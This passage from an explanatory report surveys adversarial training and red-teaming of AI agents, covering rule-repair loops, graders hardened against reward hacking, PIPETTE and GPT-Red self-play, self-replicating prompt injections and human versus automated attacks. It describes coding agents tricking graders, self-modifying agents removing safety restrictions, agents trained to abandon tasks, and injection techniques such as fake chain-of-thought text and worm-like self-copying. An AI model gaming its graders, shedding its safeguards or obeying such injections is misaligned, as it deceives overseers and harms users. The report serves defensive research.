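The other test of *RvB* is closer to the office assistant's situation. The red side tried to jailbreak Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model that Huang and colleagues chose for its weak safety training. A filter run by GPT-4o-mini checked each request against a list of written rules. For each harmful request, the red side could revise its attack up to 30 times. The blue side then read the successful attacks, looked for patterns and added rules to the list.

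In the first rounds, every harmful request got past the filter. By the fourth round, the filter stopped 45% of them. Successful attacks took 11.09 attempts on average, compared with 1.50 for the baseline. Later versions of the rules also blocked more of the attacks from earlier rounds, so new rules had not undone old ones.

A filter that blocked every request would have achieved better numbers than these, so the blue side also tested its filter on three harmless requests for each harmful one. Huang and colleagues describe the share it wrongly blocked as "near 0%". However, a model wrote the harmless requests, so they may have been easier to tell apart from attacks than real users' requests. For the office assistant, useful test cases would include an employee forwarding a suspicious email to the IT department, because a crude rule against phishing would block it.

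The final filter did far better on public lists of harmful requests. It blocked 99% of one list, up from 96% before any repairs, and 100% of another. But the same approach fails more than half the time against an attacker that revises its attempts. By the paper's definition, each round tests the rules written in the round before. The red side therefore never searched for new attacks on the last set of rules, which faced only attacks it had already found.

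The four rounds would have cost about $11 at the models' listed prices. The cost per round rose from $1.00 to $4.31, mainly because the red side needed more attempts as the filter improved.

### Checks on a repair

A regression test repeats ordinary work after a change to check whether anything has stopped working, but it protects only what it exercises. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how serious this limitation can be. Coding agents can sometimes trick the programs that automatically grade them into giving full marks. To repair these graders, the researchers had a "hacker" model look for tricks and a "fixer" model patch the grader.

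On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, the researchers accepted each patch if one reference solution still passed. That solution didn't use a standard function that most agents rely on, so the test didn't detect that the fixer had blocked the function along with the tricks. Afterwards, the researchers had the fixer loosen the excessive restrictions and compared both versions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for the attacks and the honest attempts.

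| Grader | Attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% |
| After 5 rounds | 0% | 0% |
| After 5 rounds, loosened | 61% | 98% |
| After 13 rounds | 0% | 0% |
| After 13 rounds, loosened | 0% | 98% |

After five rounds, most of the apparent protection came from rejecting everything. After 13 rounds, the grader contained real defences, and the excessive ones could be removed without letting attacks back in. The attack figures alone would not have distinguished the two.

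The fixer once tested its own work with a more typical solution, found the fault and corrected it. It then undid the correction by importing patches from other tasks that still contained the fault. A team that shares repairs between products should therefore repeat the ordinary tests after each import.

For tests on Terminal Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Zhong and colleagues accepted a patch only after a "solver" model had completed the task honestly. Successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but accepted honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%. The check ruled out patches that made a task impossible, but the solver needed to succeed only once, so a patch could still reject other correct solutions. Similarly, checking that the office assistant can delete one email doesn't show that it can still archive a finished project.

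A team should also measure safety and usefulness on the same runs. Yu and colleagues report how often a single run is both functional and secure, because separate averages leave this open. If f is the share of runs that do the work and s is the share that resist attack, the share that do both lies between

max(0, f + s − 1) and min(f, s)

If an assistant completes 80% of its tasks and resists 80% of attacks, it may do both anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time. At 60%, it resists the attack every time it fails the task, so some of its safety may come from not doing the work.

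Santander's tool turns these checks into a rule for accepting changes. It edits only a written policy, while the test cases and the judge stay fixed. It keeps a new policy if fewer attacks succeed and the share of harmless requests that pass falls by no more than two percentage points. If a team measured that fall from the previous version each time, ten accepted changes could lower the share by 20 points, so comparing with the original is safer. The test set also has to be large enough, because with 50 harmless requests, each one changes the share by two points. Because the attacks are fixed, a team still needs to search for new ones at the end.

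The blue side must not be able to edit the checks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent rewriting its own software may remove safety restrictions or find a way to get the test answers directly. It recommends keeping safeguards outside the part the agent can change and having someone review the new code before use. For the office assistant, this means the blue program could propose a new approval rule but not edit the log that shows whether the assistant followed it.

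### Whether the attacker's uncertainty always falls

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why alternating rounds should make a system steadily stronger. They describe the attacker's beliefs about the defence as a probability distribution b and measure uncertainty by its entropy,

H(b) = −Σ b(x) · log₂ b(x)

Entropy is zero if the attacker is certain and one bit if two possibilities are equally likely. They claim that it never rises from one round to the next, and that the attacker therefore moves from trial and error to increasingly specific attacks.

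But new evidence lowers entropy only on average. In the standard theorem, H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y), the term H(Y|X) is an average over all possible observations. A specific observation can raise entropy, and TU Berlin's *Joint Entropy and Conditional Entropy*, a course text, lists overlooking this as a common mistake.

Suppose the attacker believes there is a 90% chance that the blue side repaired only one page of the pharmacy application and a 10% chance that it repaired them all. The entropy of this belief is 0.47 bits. The attacker then tries another page, where the attack would work 90% of the time if the blue side repaired only one page and 10% of the time if it repaired them all.

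- The attack works, which has a probability of 82%. The attacker is now almost 99% sure that the repair was narrow, and entropy falls to about 0.10 bits.
- The attack fails, which has a probability of 18%. Both explanations are now equally likely, and entropy rises to 1 bit.

The attacker's average uncertainty afterwards is 0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.26 bits, which is lower than before, as the theorem requires. But in 18% of cases, its uncertainty rises to 1 bit, more than twice what it started with.

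The theorem also assumes that the unknown thing stays the same. Here the blue side rewrites the code between rounds, so what the attacker learned about the old defence may no longer be true. The attacker's uncertainty about the current defence can then rise, even on average.

The measured results don't depend on the theory, so none of this undermines them. But the theory can't guarantee that each round leaves the system safer than the last. In the KernelBench tests, the loosened graders let through 2% of attacks after two rounds, 61% after five and none after eight. A team should therefore keep and compare every version instead of assuming the latest is the best.

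### Choosing a repair

The simplest repair is often to remove a permission. If the office assistant has no tool for deleting mail, an email cannot make it delete any. Requiring confirmation is nearly as strong if the software enforces it, but much weaker if the requirement is only a sentence in the system prompt. Removing permissions is not always enough, though. The starting systems in *MaMa* already had tool limits, and attackers still did serious damage with the remaining tools.

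A rule or patch suits a weakness with a clear cause. Redesign makes more sense when attacks keep passing through the same unchecked agent, because another rule for that agent won't help if an attacker can replace its instructions.

Sometimes the main problem is the model, which accounted for most of the variation in attack success in *OpenART*. That comparison used ready-made agent programs, so it may understate what a deliberate redesign could achieve. Still, a team whose repairs keep failing should consider another model, or retraining if it has the weights. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that retraining led to 95% fewer harmful outputs, with a 5% increase in refusals.

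| Repair | When to choose it | Cost in ordinary work | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission cut | One tool or action causes the harm, and few tasks need it | The assistant loses every task that needs the permission, or the employee has to approve each one | Minutes to make, plus a retest |
| Rule or patch | The team can identify the cause of the failure | Between almost nothing, in Huang and colleagues' tests, and 11 points fewer honest solutions accepted, in Zhong and colleagues' | Several rounds of attack and repair, with more effort per round as the attacks get harder |
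| Redesign | Harm keeps passing through an agent that nothing checks | Little or no loss of quality in Nöther and colleagues' main tests, but extra steps for each reviewed action | Two to five days of computing per search, and a retest when the tools change |
| Retraining | The team controls the weights, and the same weakness appears in many configurations | More refusals, by 5% in the FAR.AI example | Usually the longest, because every product that uses the model needs a retest |

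## Training attacker and defender models against each other

Retraining makes the model itself more resistant to attacks, so every product that uses it benefits. The developer that rents out the office assistant's model can do this, as can anyone who runs a model with public weights.

### Two training schedules

In the simpler schedule, the red side first attacks a frozen model (one whose weights don't change) and saves every attack that works. The blue side then trains the model on the saved attacks. OpenAI did something similar with the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which tried out its prompt injections on a simulation of the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI's automated red-teaming found a new class of injections and that the company responded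 with an update that included a newly trained model.

The other schedule, self-play, trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. Whenever the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker has to find a new one, which then becomes training material for the defender.

The two-stage schedule is easier to run, but the saved attacks reflect only the old model's weaknesses. *PIPETTE* uses this schedule and acknowledges that a single pass can't find weaknesses that exist only in the retrained model. Self-play keeps the attacks up to date, but training can go wrong in more ways when both models are changing. OpenAI combined the schedules for GPT-5.6. It used self-play to produce a strong attacker, GPT-Red, then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections.

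### Rewards for the attacker and the defender

The attacker's basic reward is 1 if the agent carries out the planted instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The defender's reward needs more care. He and colleagues use

r = U · (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the planted instruction. Both are otherwise 0. The agent therefore earns the reward only if it does its job and ignores the injection.

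Rewarding resistance alone, with r = 1 − A, would teach the agent to abandon tasks. Suppose the office assistant can respond to a poisoned email by stopping work or carrying on. Stopping always defeats the injection. If the assistant carries on, it completes the task safely 80% of the time and obeys the injection the other 20%. When only resistance counts, stopping earns 1 and carrying on earns 0.8 on average, so training favours stopping. With the full reward, stopping earns 0 and carrying on still earns 0.8 on average.

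A quarter of the defender's training tasks in *PIPETTE* contain no injection, and the main reward for those tasks depends only on finishing them. Without such tasks, an agent might learn to treat every email as if it contained an injection.

### More successful attacks, weaker defender

*PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, first tested the common assumption that an attacker that compromises more tasks also supplies better training material. The paper compared two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both trained by reinforcement learning, on the same 560 tasks from AgentDyn. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and collected 4,282.

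They then trained the model on each collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts the attacked tasks and receives the defender's reward. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent learns to copy what the original model did on the same task without an injection. They repeated all this with Llama-3.1-8B.

The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that were absent from the defenders' training. ChatInject, a static attack, imitates the formatting that separates the turns of a conversation. The other two were TAP and the evolutionary search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, each with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column is for *PIPETTE*'s own attacker.

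| Model | Training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | *PIPETTE*'s attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In the first row, the defender trained on PISmith's larger collection did much worse, with an attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other defender. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, stresses that the test was small. If the two defenders were equally robust and their results were independent samples, a gap of at least eight tasks would occur by chance about one time in ten.

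PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings, but the differences outside the first row are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 injections against 1,671), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of a larger one. In the first row, general caution may also explain some of the extra resistance of the Qwen defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, since it completed only 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the one trained on PISmith's.

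The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defender. They don't show that larger collections usually make defenders worse.

### Mode collapse

He et al. attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, in which a trained attacker repeats a few successful techniques instead of finding new ones. The problem is older than these tools. In 2024, OpenAI observed that automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that didn't work.

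The usual training method encourages this. Both PISmith and RL-Hammer write a group of injections for each task and compare each one's reward r with the rest of its group, using

(r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive result makes similar injections more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an attacker writes six injections, of which five use a familiar trick and succeed, while one tries something new and fails. Each familiar injection scores +0.45 and the new one scores −2.24, so the attacker learns to avoid the new idea after a single failure. If the new idea had worked, it would have earned no more than the familiar trick.

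PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures against repetition, but these measures target wording. PISmith rewards the attacker for less predictable word choices, and reduces that reward once the attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer tested rewards for injections that shared few phrases or had different embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It reports that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same technique.

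Injections that use the same technique can be worded very differently, because names, addresses and amounts make up much of their text. For example, a message about an invoice and one about a flight may share almost no words, yet both may work by claiming that the user's task is already complete. A defender trained on thousands of such messages may learn to resist that claim and little else.

### A dictionary of techniques

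*PIPETTE*'s attacker earns an extra reward for successful injections whose techniques are new. To recognise them, the system builds a dictionary of the techniques it has already seen:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains in general terms how it diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers.
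3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic vectors from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations, using only a few for each.
4. A language model names and describes each basic vector. One entry, for example, covers injections that disguise the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own task list.

The third step minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the dictionary's entries, and Γ says how much of each entry goes into each explanation. The first term measures how badly the entries rebuild the explanations. The second adds up the sizes of all the numbers in Γ, which favours solutions where most of them are zero. This allows for injections that combine several techniques.

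For each new injection, the system finds the entries that best rebuild its explanation. A grader model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely those entries account for the way the injection works, and the system rescales the rating to a score E between 0 and 1. The coverage reward is

A · (1 − E)

with A as before. A successful injection that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra, while a successful one that it can't explain earns up to 1. Failed injections earn nothing, so the attacker can't profit from strange text that doesn't work. A new technique therefore still has to succeed once before the attacker benefits from it.

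The system compares the coverage rewards within a group separately from the basic rewards. If all six injections in a group succeed, they get the same basic reward, but the unfamiliar ones still get a higher coverage reward.

The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, because otherwise the attacker could find one technique missing from the first version and repeat it indefinitely. Each rebuild keeps the old records, since a dictionary based only on recent attacks would let the attacker return to older techniques that it no longer covered. The system adds only new records that the current dictionary explains poorly.

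To check for mode collapse, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks and used a grader's ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionaries explained the ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith stopped improving early. *PIPETTE*'s attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. However, nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human judgements, and *PIPETTE*'s attacker had been trained using the same kind of rating.

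Training on *PIPETTE*'s attacks produced the most robust defender in all four settings. But its attacker also compromised the most tasks and collected the most injections (8,299 on Qwen), so the defender's robustness could have come from the variety of the attacks or from their number. Training defenders on equally large collections, gathered by the same attacker with and without the coverage reward, would better separate the two effects.

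### Teaching the defender to finish its work

SFT made the agents hardest to hijack, but on Llama it also made them much less useful. Even with *PIPETTE*'s attacks, Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. RL reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it, leaving Llama at 35.1%. One likely reason is that the defender's reward is 0 both for an agent that obeys the attacker and for one that resists but gives up too early, although they need different corrections.

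He and colleagues made two additions. The first trains the agent to reason, before it acts, about whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. A judge model rewards the agent for this reasoning.

The second addition scores individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The system takes what the agent wrote and asks how likely the same model would have been to write each token after a note telling it to ignore the injection, and after a matching note telling it to obey. The token's score is

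ln( P(token | ignore) / P(token | obey) )

Suppose the token that begins a "delete" command has a probability of 0.02 after the first note and 0.50 after the second. Its score is ln(0.02/0.50), or −3.2, so training makes the agent less likely to write it at that point. The system limits how much any one token can count. It uses two notes in the same format because a single note would also change the prompt's form, and the agent might learn to imitate that change.

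With both additions, Qwen completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before any training and 58 after plain RL. These differences are small enough to be noise. Llama also ended up about where it started, so the full method probably did little or no harm to either model's performance on ordinary tasks.

### How well the trained agents resisted

Static attacks almost never worked against agents trained with *PIPETTE*. Across five kinds of attack on AgentDojo, the average success rate was 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama. On Qwen, ChatInject succeeded less often against a filter called PromptGuard (0.24%) than against *PIPETTE* (1.43%). But the agent with the filter completed only 16% of its users' tasks during those attacks, while the agent trained with *PIPETTE* completed 58%. The filter discards any data it flags, including the parts the agent needs.

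Adaptive attacks were a harder test. The table compares how the trained agents, the original models and two other defences that retrain the model performed against them. It shows the share of the 40 tasks on which each attack succeeded, and how often the agent completed the user's task during the evolutionary search.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Evolutionary search | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
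| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *PIPETTE* | 0% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | *PIPETTE* | 2.5% | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50% | 92.5% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | *PIPETTE* | 5% | 10% | 82.5% |

The drops on the two larger models are too big to be luck. The exact rates are much less certain, because each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The two successes in 40 tasks on Qwen3.6-27B are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

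Running both searches on all 420 available tasks could have taken more than 200,000 runs for each defence, so He and colleagues chose 40 on which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. They preferred cases where the agent had also done the user's work. The success rates therefore apply to tasks on which that model was known to be vulnerable, and don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across all 420. Other models may not be vulnerable on the same tasks, and the evolutionary search succeeded on only seven of the 40 against the undefended Llama.

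The attacking model had four billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to *PIPETTE*. It broke most tasks on the two larger models before training. But earlier results on the capability gap between attacker and target suggest that a stronger attacker would do better, and one trained against the finished agents might too.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Self-play replaces a single round of attack and retraining with a very large number of small rounds. Its theoretical appeal comes from game theory. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker writes a prompt and the defender replies. A reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1, with negative scores for unsafe replies. The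 defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches one, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sent. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0. The result then follows in two steps:

- The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so its average score in equilibrium must be at least 0.
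- If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0. In equilibrium the attacker has no such improvement available, so no such prompt exists.

"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness. A defender that refuses every request satisfies it, and can even be in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only requests that should be refused, because a defender that never receives harmless questions has no incentive to answer them.

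*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing a harmless question therefore breaks the equilibrium if a helpful answer would score higher. In practice, Liu and colleagues discourage such refusals by mixing in harmless requests that look suspicious and penalising the defender for refusing them.

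The theorem doesn't directly apply to agents that face planted instructions. Under *PIPETTE*'s reward, an agent scores 0 whether it gives up or obeys the attacker, so a guarantee of "at least 0" wouldn't rule out obeying the attacker. GPT-Red's rewards are mostly not zero-sum either. If an injection fails but the defender doesn't finish its task, both sides lose.

### Why training may cycle or stall

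Training may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose an attacker can use two tricks, and a defender with limited capacity can resist only one at a time. When the defender learns to resist the first trick, the attacker switches to the second. The defender then learns to resist the second but loses its resistance to the first, and the attacker switches back. In equilibrium, each side would choose between the tricks at random, and half the attacks would succeed. If training keeps cycling instead, a test against the current attacker might show a success rate of 0%, even though an attacker using the other trick would succeed every time.

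Real models can learn to resist many tricks at once, so cycling mainly results from forgetting. Developers can detect cycling by testing saved versions of each side against earlier and later versions of the other, as Wallace and colleagues did in their work on GPT-Red. In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered as the attacker found another. But later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, and the defender improved fairly steadily on separate tests, which suggests progress rather than cycling.

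Training can also stall if the defender gets too far ahead, because the attacker needs some successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents this by training the attacker on a curriculum before the two models start learning together. The same problem may rule out a second pass of *PIPETTE*, since He et al. suspect that a new attacker would succeed too rarely against the hardened model to start learning.

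Self-play reduces mode collapse but doesn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, while self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained against a fixed model tended to collapse, but their early self-play runs, which had only one defender, often collapsed too.

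Their solution was to use many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick beats them all and the attacker has to probe for each one's weakness. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks developed against one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. *PIPETTE* instead changes the attacker's reward and uses only one target. It isn't clear which approach works better, or whether combining them would help.

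### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. They built the scenarios by adapting ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. Each round of self-play goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as leaking a password) and a place where the attack will go, such as the body of an email.
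2. GPT-Red writes attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. It then submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario, in which case GPT-Red earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its work.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its task. Training then updates both.

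GPT-Red may alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can't edit files that hold the user's own standing instructions. An attacker with unlimited access would learn attacks that no outsider could carry out, and training the defender against them would be wasted.

The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. In smaller controlled experiments, they compared defenders trained against a fixed model that wrote a single attack, a fixed model that could revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest.

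GPT-Red also found better attacks than human testers did in one comparison. It also successfully attacked a live vending-machine agent, which showed that it could attack systems outside its training.

### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its paper and announcement differ), so GPT-5.1 is the natural baseline. One of those early versions discovered what OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the target model's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. OpenAI says in its announcement that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives 94.8% and 4.1%.

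OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. A direct injection comes from the user and tries to override the system prompt, so this figure is weak evidence about poisoned emails. It is also an average over attempts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The hardest tests get less attention. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes code, out of its training against injections. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The results on the stronger half overstate the everyday risk because the researchers selected those attacks for their success. Still,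 the training only partly carried over to new situations.

GPT-Red's low success rates against GPT-5.6 are less informative than they look because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker, as described earlier, did considerably better.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* says the company considers the model too dangerous to share. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that the model's skills don't reach attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means almost all the evidence for GPT-Red's effectiveness comes from OpenAI.

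Wallace and colleagues report how much computing the run used only relative to other runs, not in absolute terms. They also don't compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and some of the improvement may come from better general reasoning. The controlled experiments suggest that self-play contributed, but they don't show how much.

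The evidence on usefulness is also incomplete. OpenAI says in its announcement that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it checked whether the model refused too many legitimate requests. The paper mentions such tests but doesn't give their scores. He et al. published completion rates for ordinary tasks alongside every defence, which makes the trade-off between security and usefulness much easier to judge.

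Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6's resistance to injections in text therefore may not extend to those areas.

### Self-replicating injections

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a kind of prompt injection that spreads like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) explains that these injections instruct the agent to carry out the attacker's task and to copy the injection into something that others will read. In one example, an agent answering an email quoted the whole message in its reply, including the planted instruction. If the recipient also used an agent to read email, that agent might do the same.

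OpenAI found the attack on June 27, about three months before it published the details. It observed no effects outside simulated tools, and its examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. The attack worked on internal models based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in a more complicated case involving Slack, GPT-5.5.

According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the attacker produced self-replicating injections because OpenAI had added a training goal that required the injection to make the target model repeat it in a public output. Self-play and coverage rewards can widen the range of techniques an attacker uses, but someone still has to decide which harms it should try to cause. OpenAI now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's goals so that future models will be exposed to such attacks in training.

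Without waiting for those models, the makers of the office assistant could stop it from quoting incoming messages in full and require the employee's approval before it sends the same text to many people.

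## How automated search compares with manual red-teaming

The makers of the office assistant could also pay people to attack it. Three studies have compared human attackers with automated ones. In one, a crowd of contestants beat the program. In another, the program succeeded more than six times as often as people did. The results differ largely because the studies counted people's successes in different ways.

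### How a company runs a manual test

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI begins a manual test by listing its open questions about the system and the relevant threat models, then looks for testers who can answer those questions. For GPT-4, it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. The makers of the office assistant might recruit a bookkeeper who has seen invoice fraud as well as a security specialist.

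The company then chooses which version to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but some findings will be out of date by release. Testing the finished product shows what users will face, but if this happens after release, users may meet the problems first.

Testers exploring new risks usually get open-ended instructions. More structured tests specify the subject, threat model and reporting format. API access lets testers run scripts, while the ordinary product interface encourages them to behave like real users.

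Testers record each conversation that went wrong, the type of problem, how serious it is and how they reached that rating. The company then has to decide whether the behaviour breaks one of its policies, and may need to write a new policy if none covers it. For instance, testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. OpenAI responded with safeguards and an automated test that detects when the model departs from the approved voice.

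Manual testing is slow and expensive, and reading harmful material all day can damage testers' mental health. Manual test results also go out of date when the product changes.

### Open competitions

A company can also invite the public to red-team models. The security company Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024, in which 631 people made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models. It then set up a permanent platform, the Arena.

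*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes Gray Swan's redesigned Arena, which opened in October with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Contestants attack agents in simulated environments. They must stay in charge of these agents, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores one that starts misbehaving. Gray Swan also runs private contests, some on models without safeguards, for vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements.

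Contests attract people a company might never think to hire. The most successful tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

The most detailed results come from an earlier Arena contest, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without telling the user.

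Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. They asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The share of scenarios with at least one success can be much higher still. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 worked, yet contestants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) similarly reports about one violation in every 25 chats on the Arena, although contestants broke every agent they attacked.

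### Scripts and hand-written attacks on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people try to get language models to reveal hidden codes. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated any of their work on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

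Mulla and colleagues say that 5.2% of users used automation. Their detailed figures suggest that this percentage refers to pairings of a user with a challenge they tried, since 347 of about 6,600 such pairings involved automation.

The choice of challenge explains little of the gap. A rough calculation from the published rates for each challenge suggests that manual users would have succeeded about 48% of the time if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the users who automated. But users chose whether to automate, and those who can write a script may also be better at finding attacks.

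Mulla and colleagues' method of identifying automation may also have widened the gap. They first labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They then sorted the less obvious cases with language models and a trained classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of requests. These criteria partly separate persistent users from those who gave up, since someone who typed three messages and left would count as a manual failure.

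Automated sessions certainly involved more attempts than manual ones, but it isn't clear how many more. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8 for manual ones. An average of 472.5 across 868 automated sessions would come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains. If the manual average is right, the automated one can't be above about 72.

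Successful manual attempts were often faster than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. Mulla and colleagues credit human intuition, especially on creative tasks. In one case, a person obtained the code on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. However, as the researchers acknowledge, few people would write a script for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the automated times come mostly from harder cases. The evidence that people are particularly quick at creative tasks is weak, partly because one of the largest speed advantages for manual work, 3.9 minutes against 25.8, was on a challenge the researchers classed as systematic exploration.

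### A crowd, three individuals and a search program

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with people in a red-teaming contest, using 29 scenarios that both had attempted. More than 500 people took part, though not everyone tried every scenario. Each scenario combined an AgentDojo task with a model and, in most cases, a defence.

Human red-teamers collectively broke all 29 scenarios. The automated program broke 69% of them, using at most 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program.

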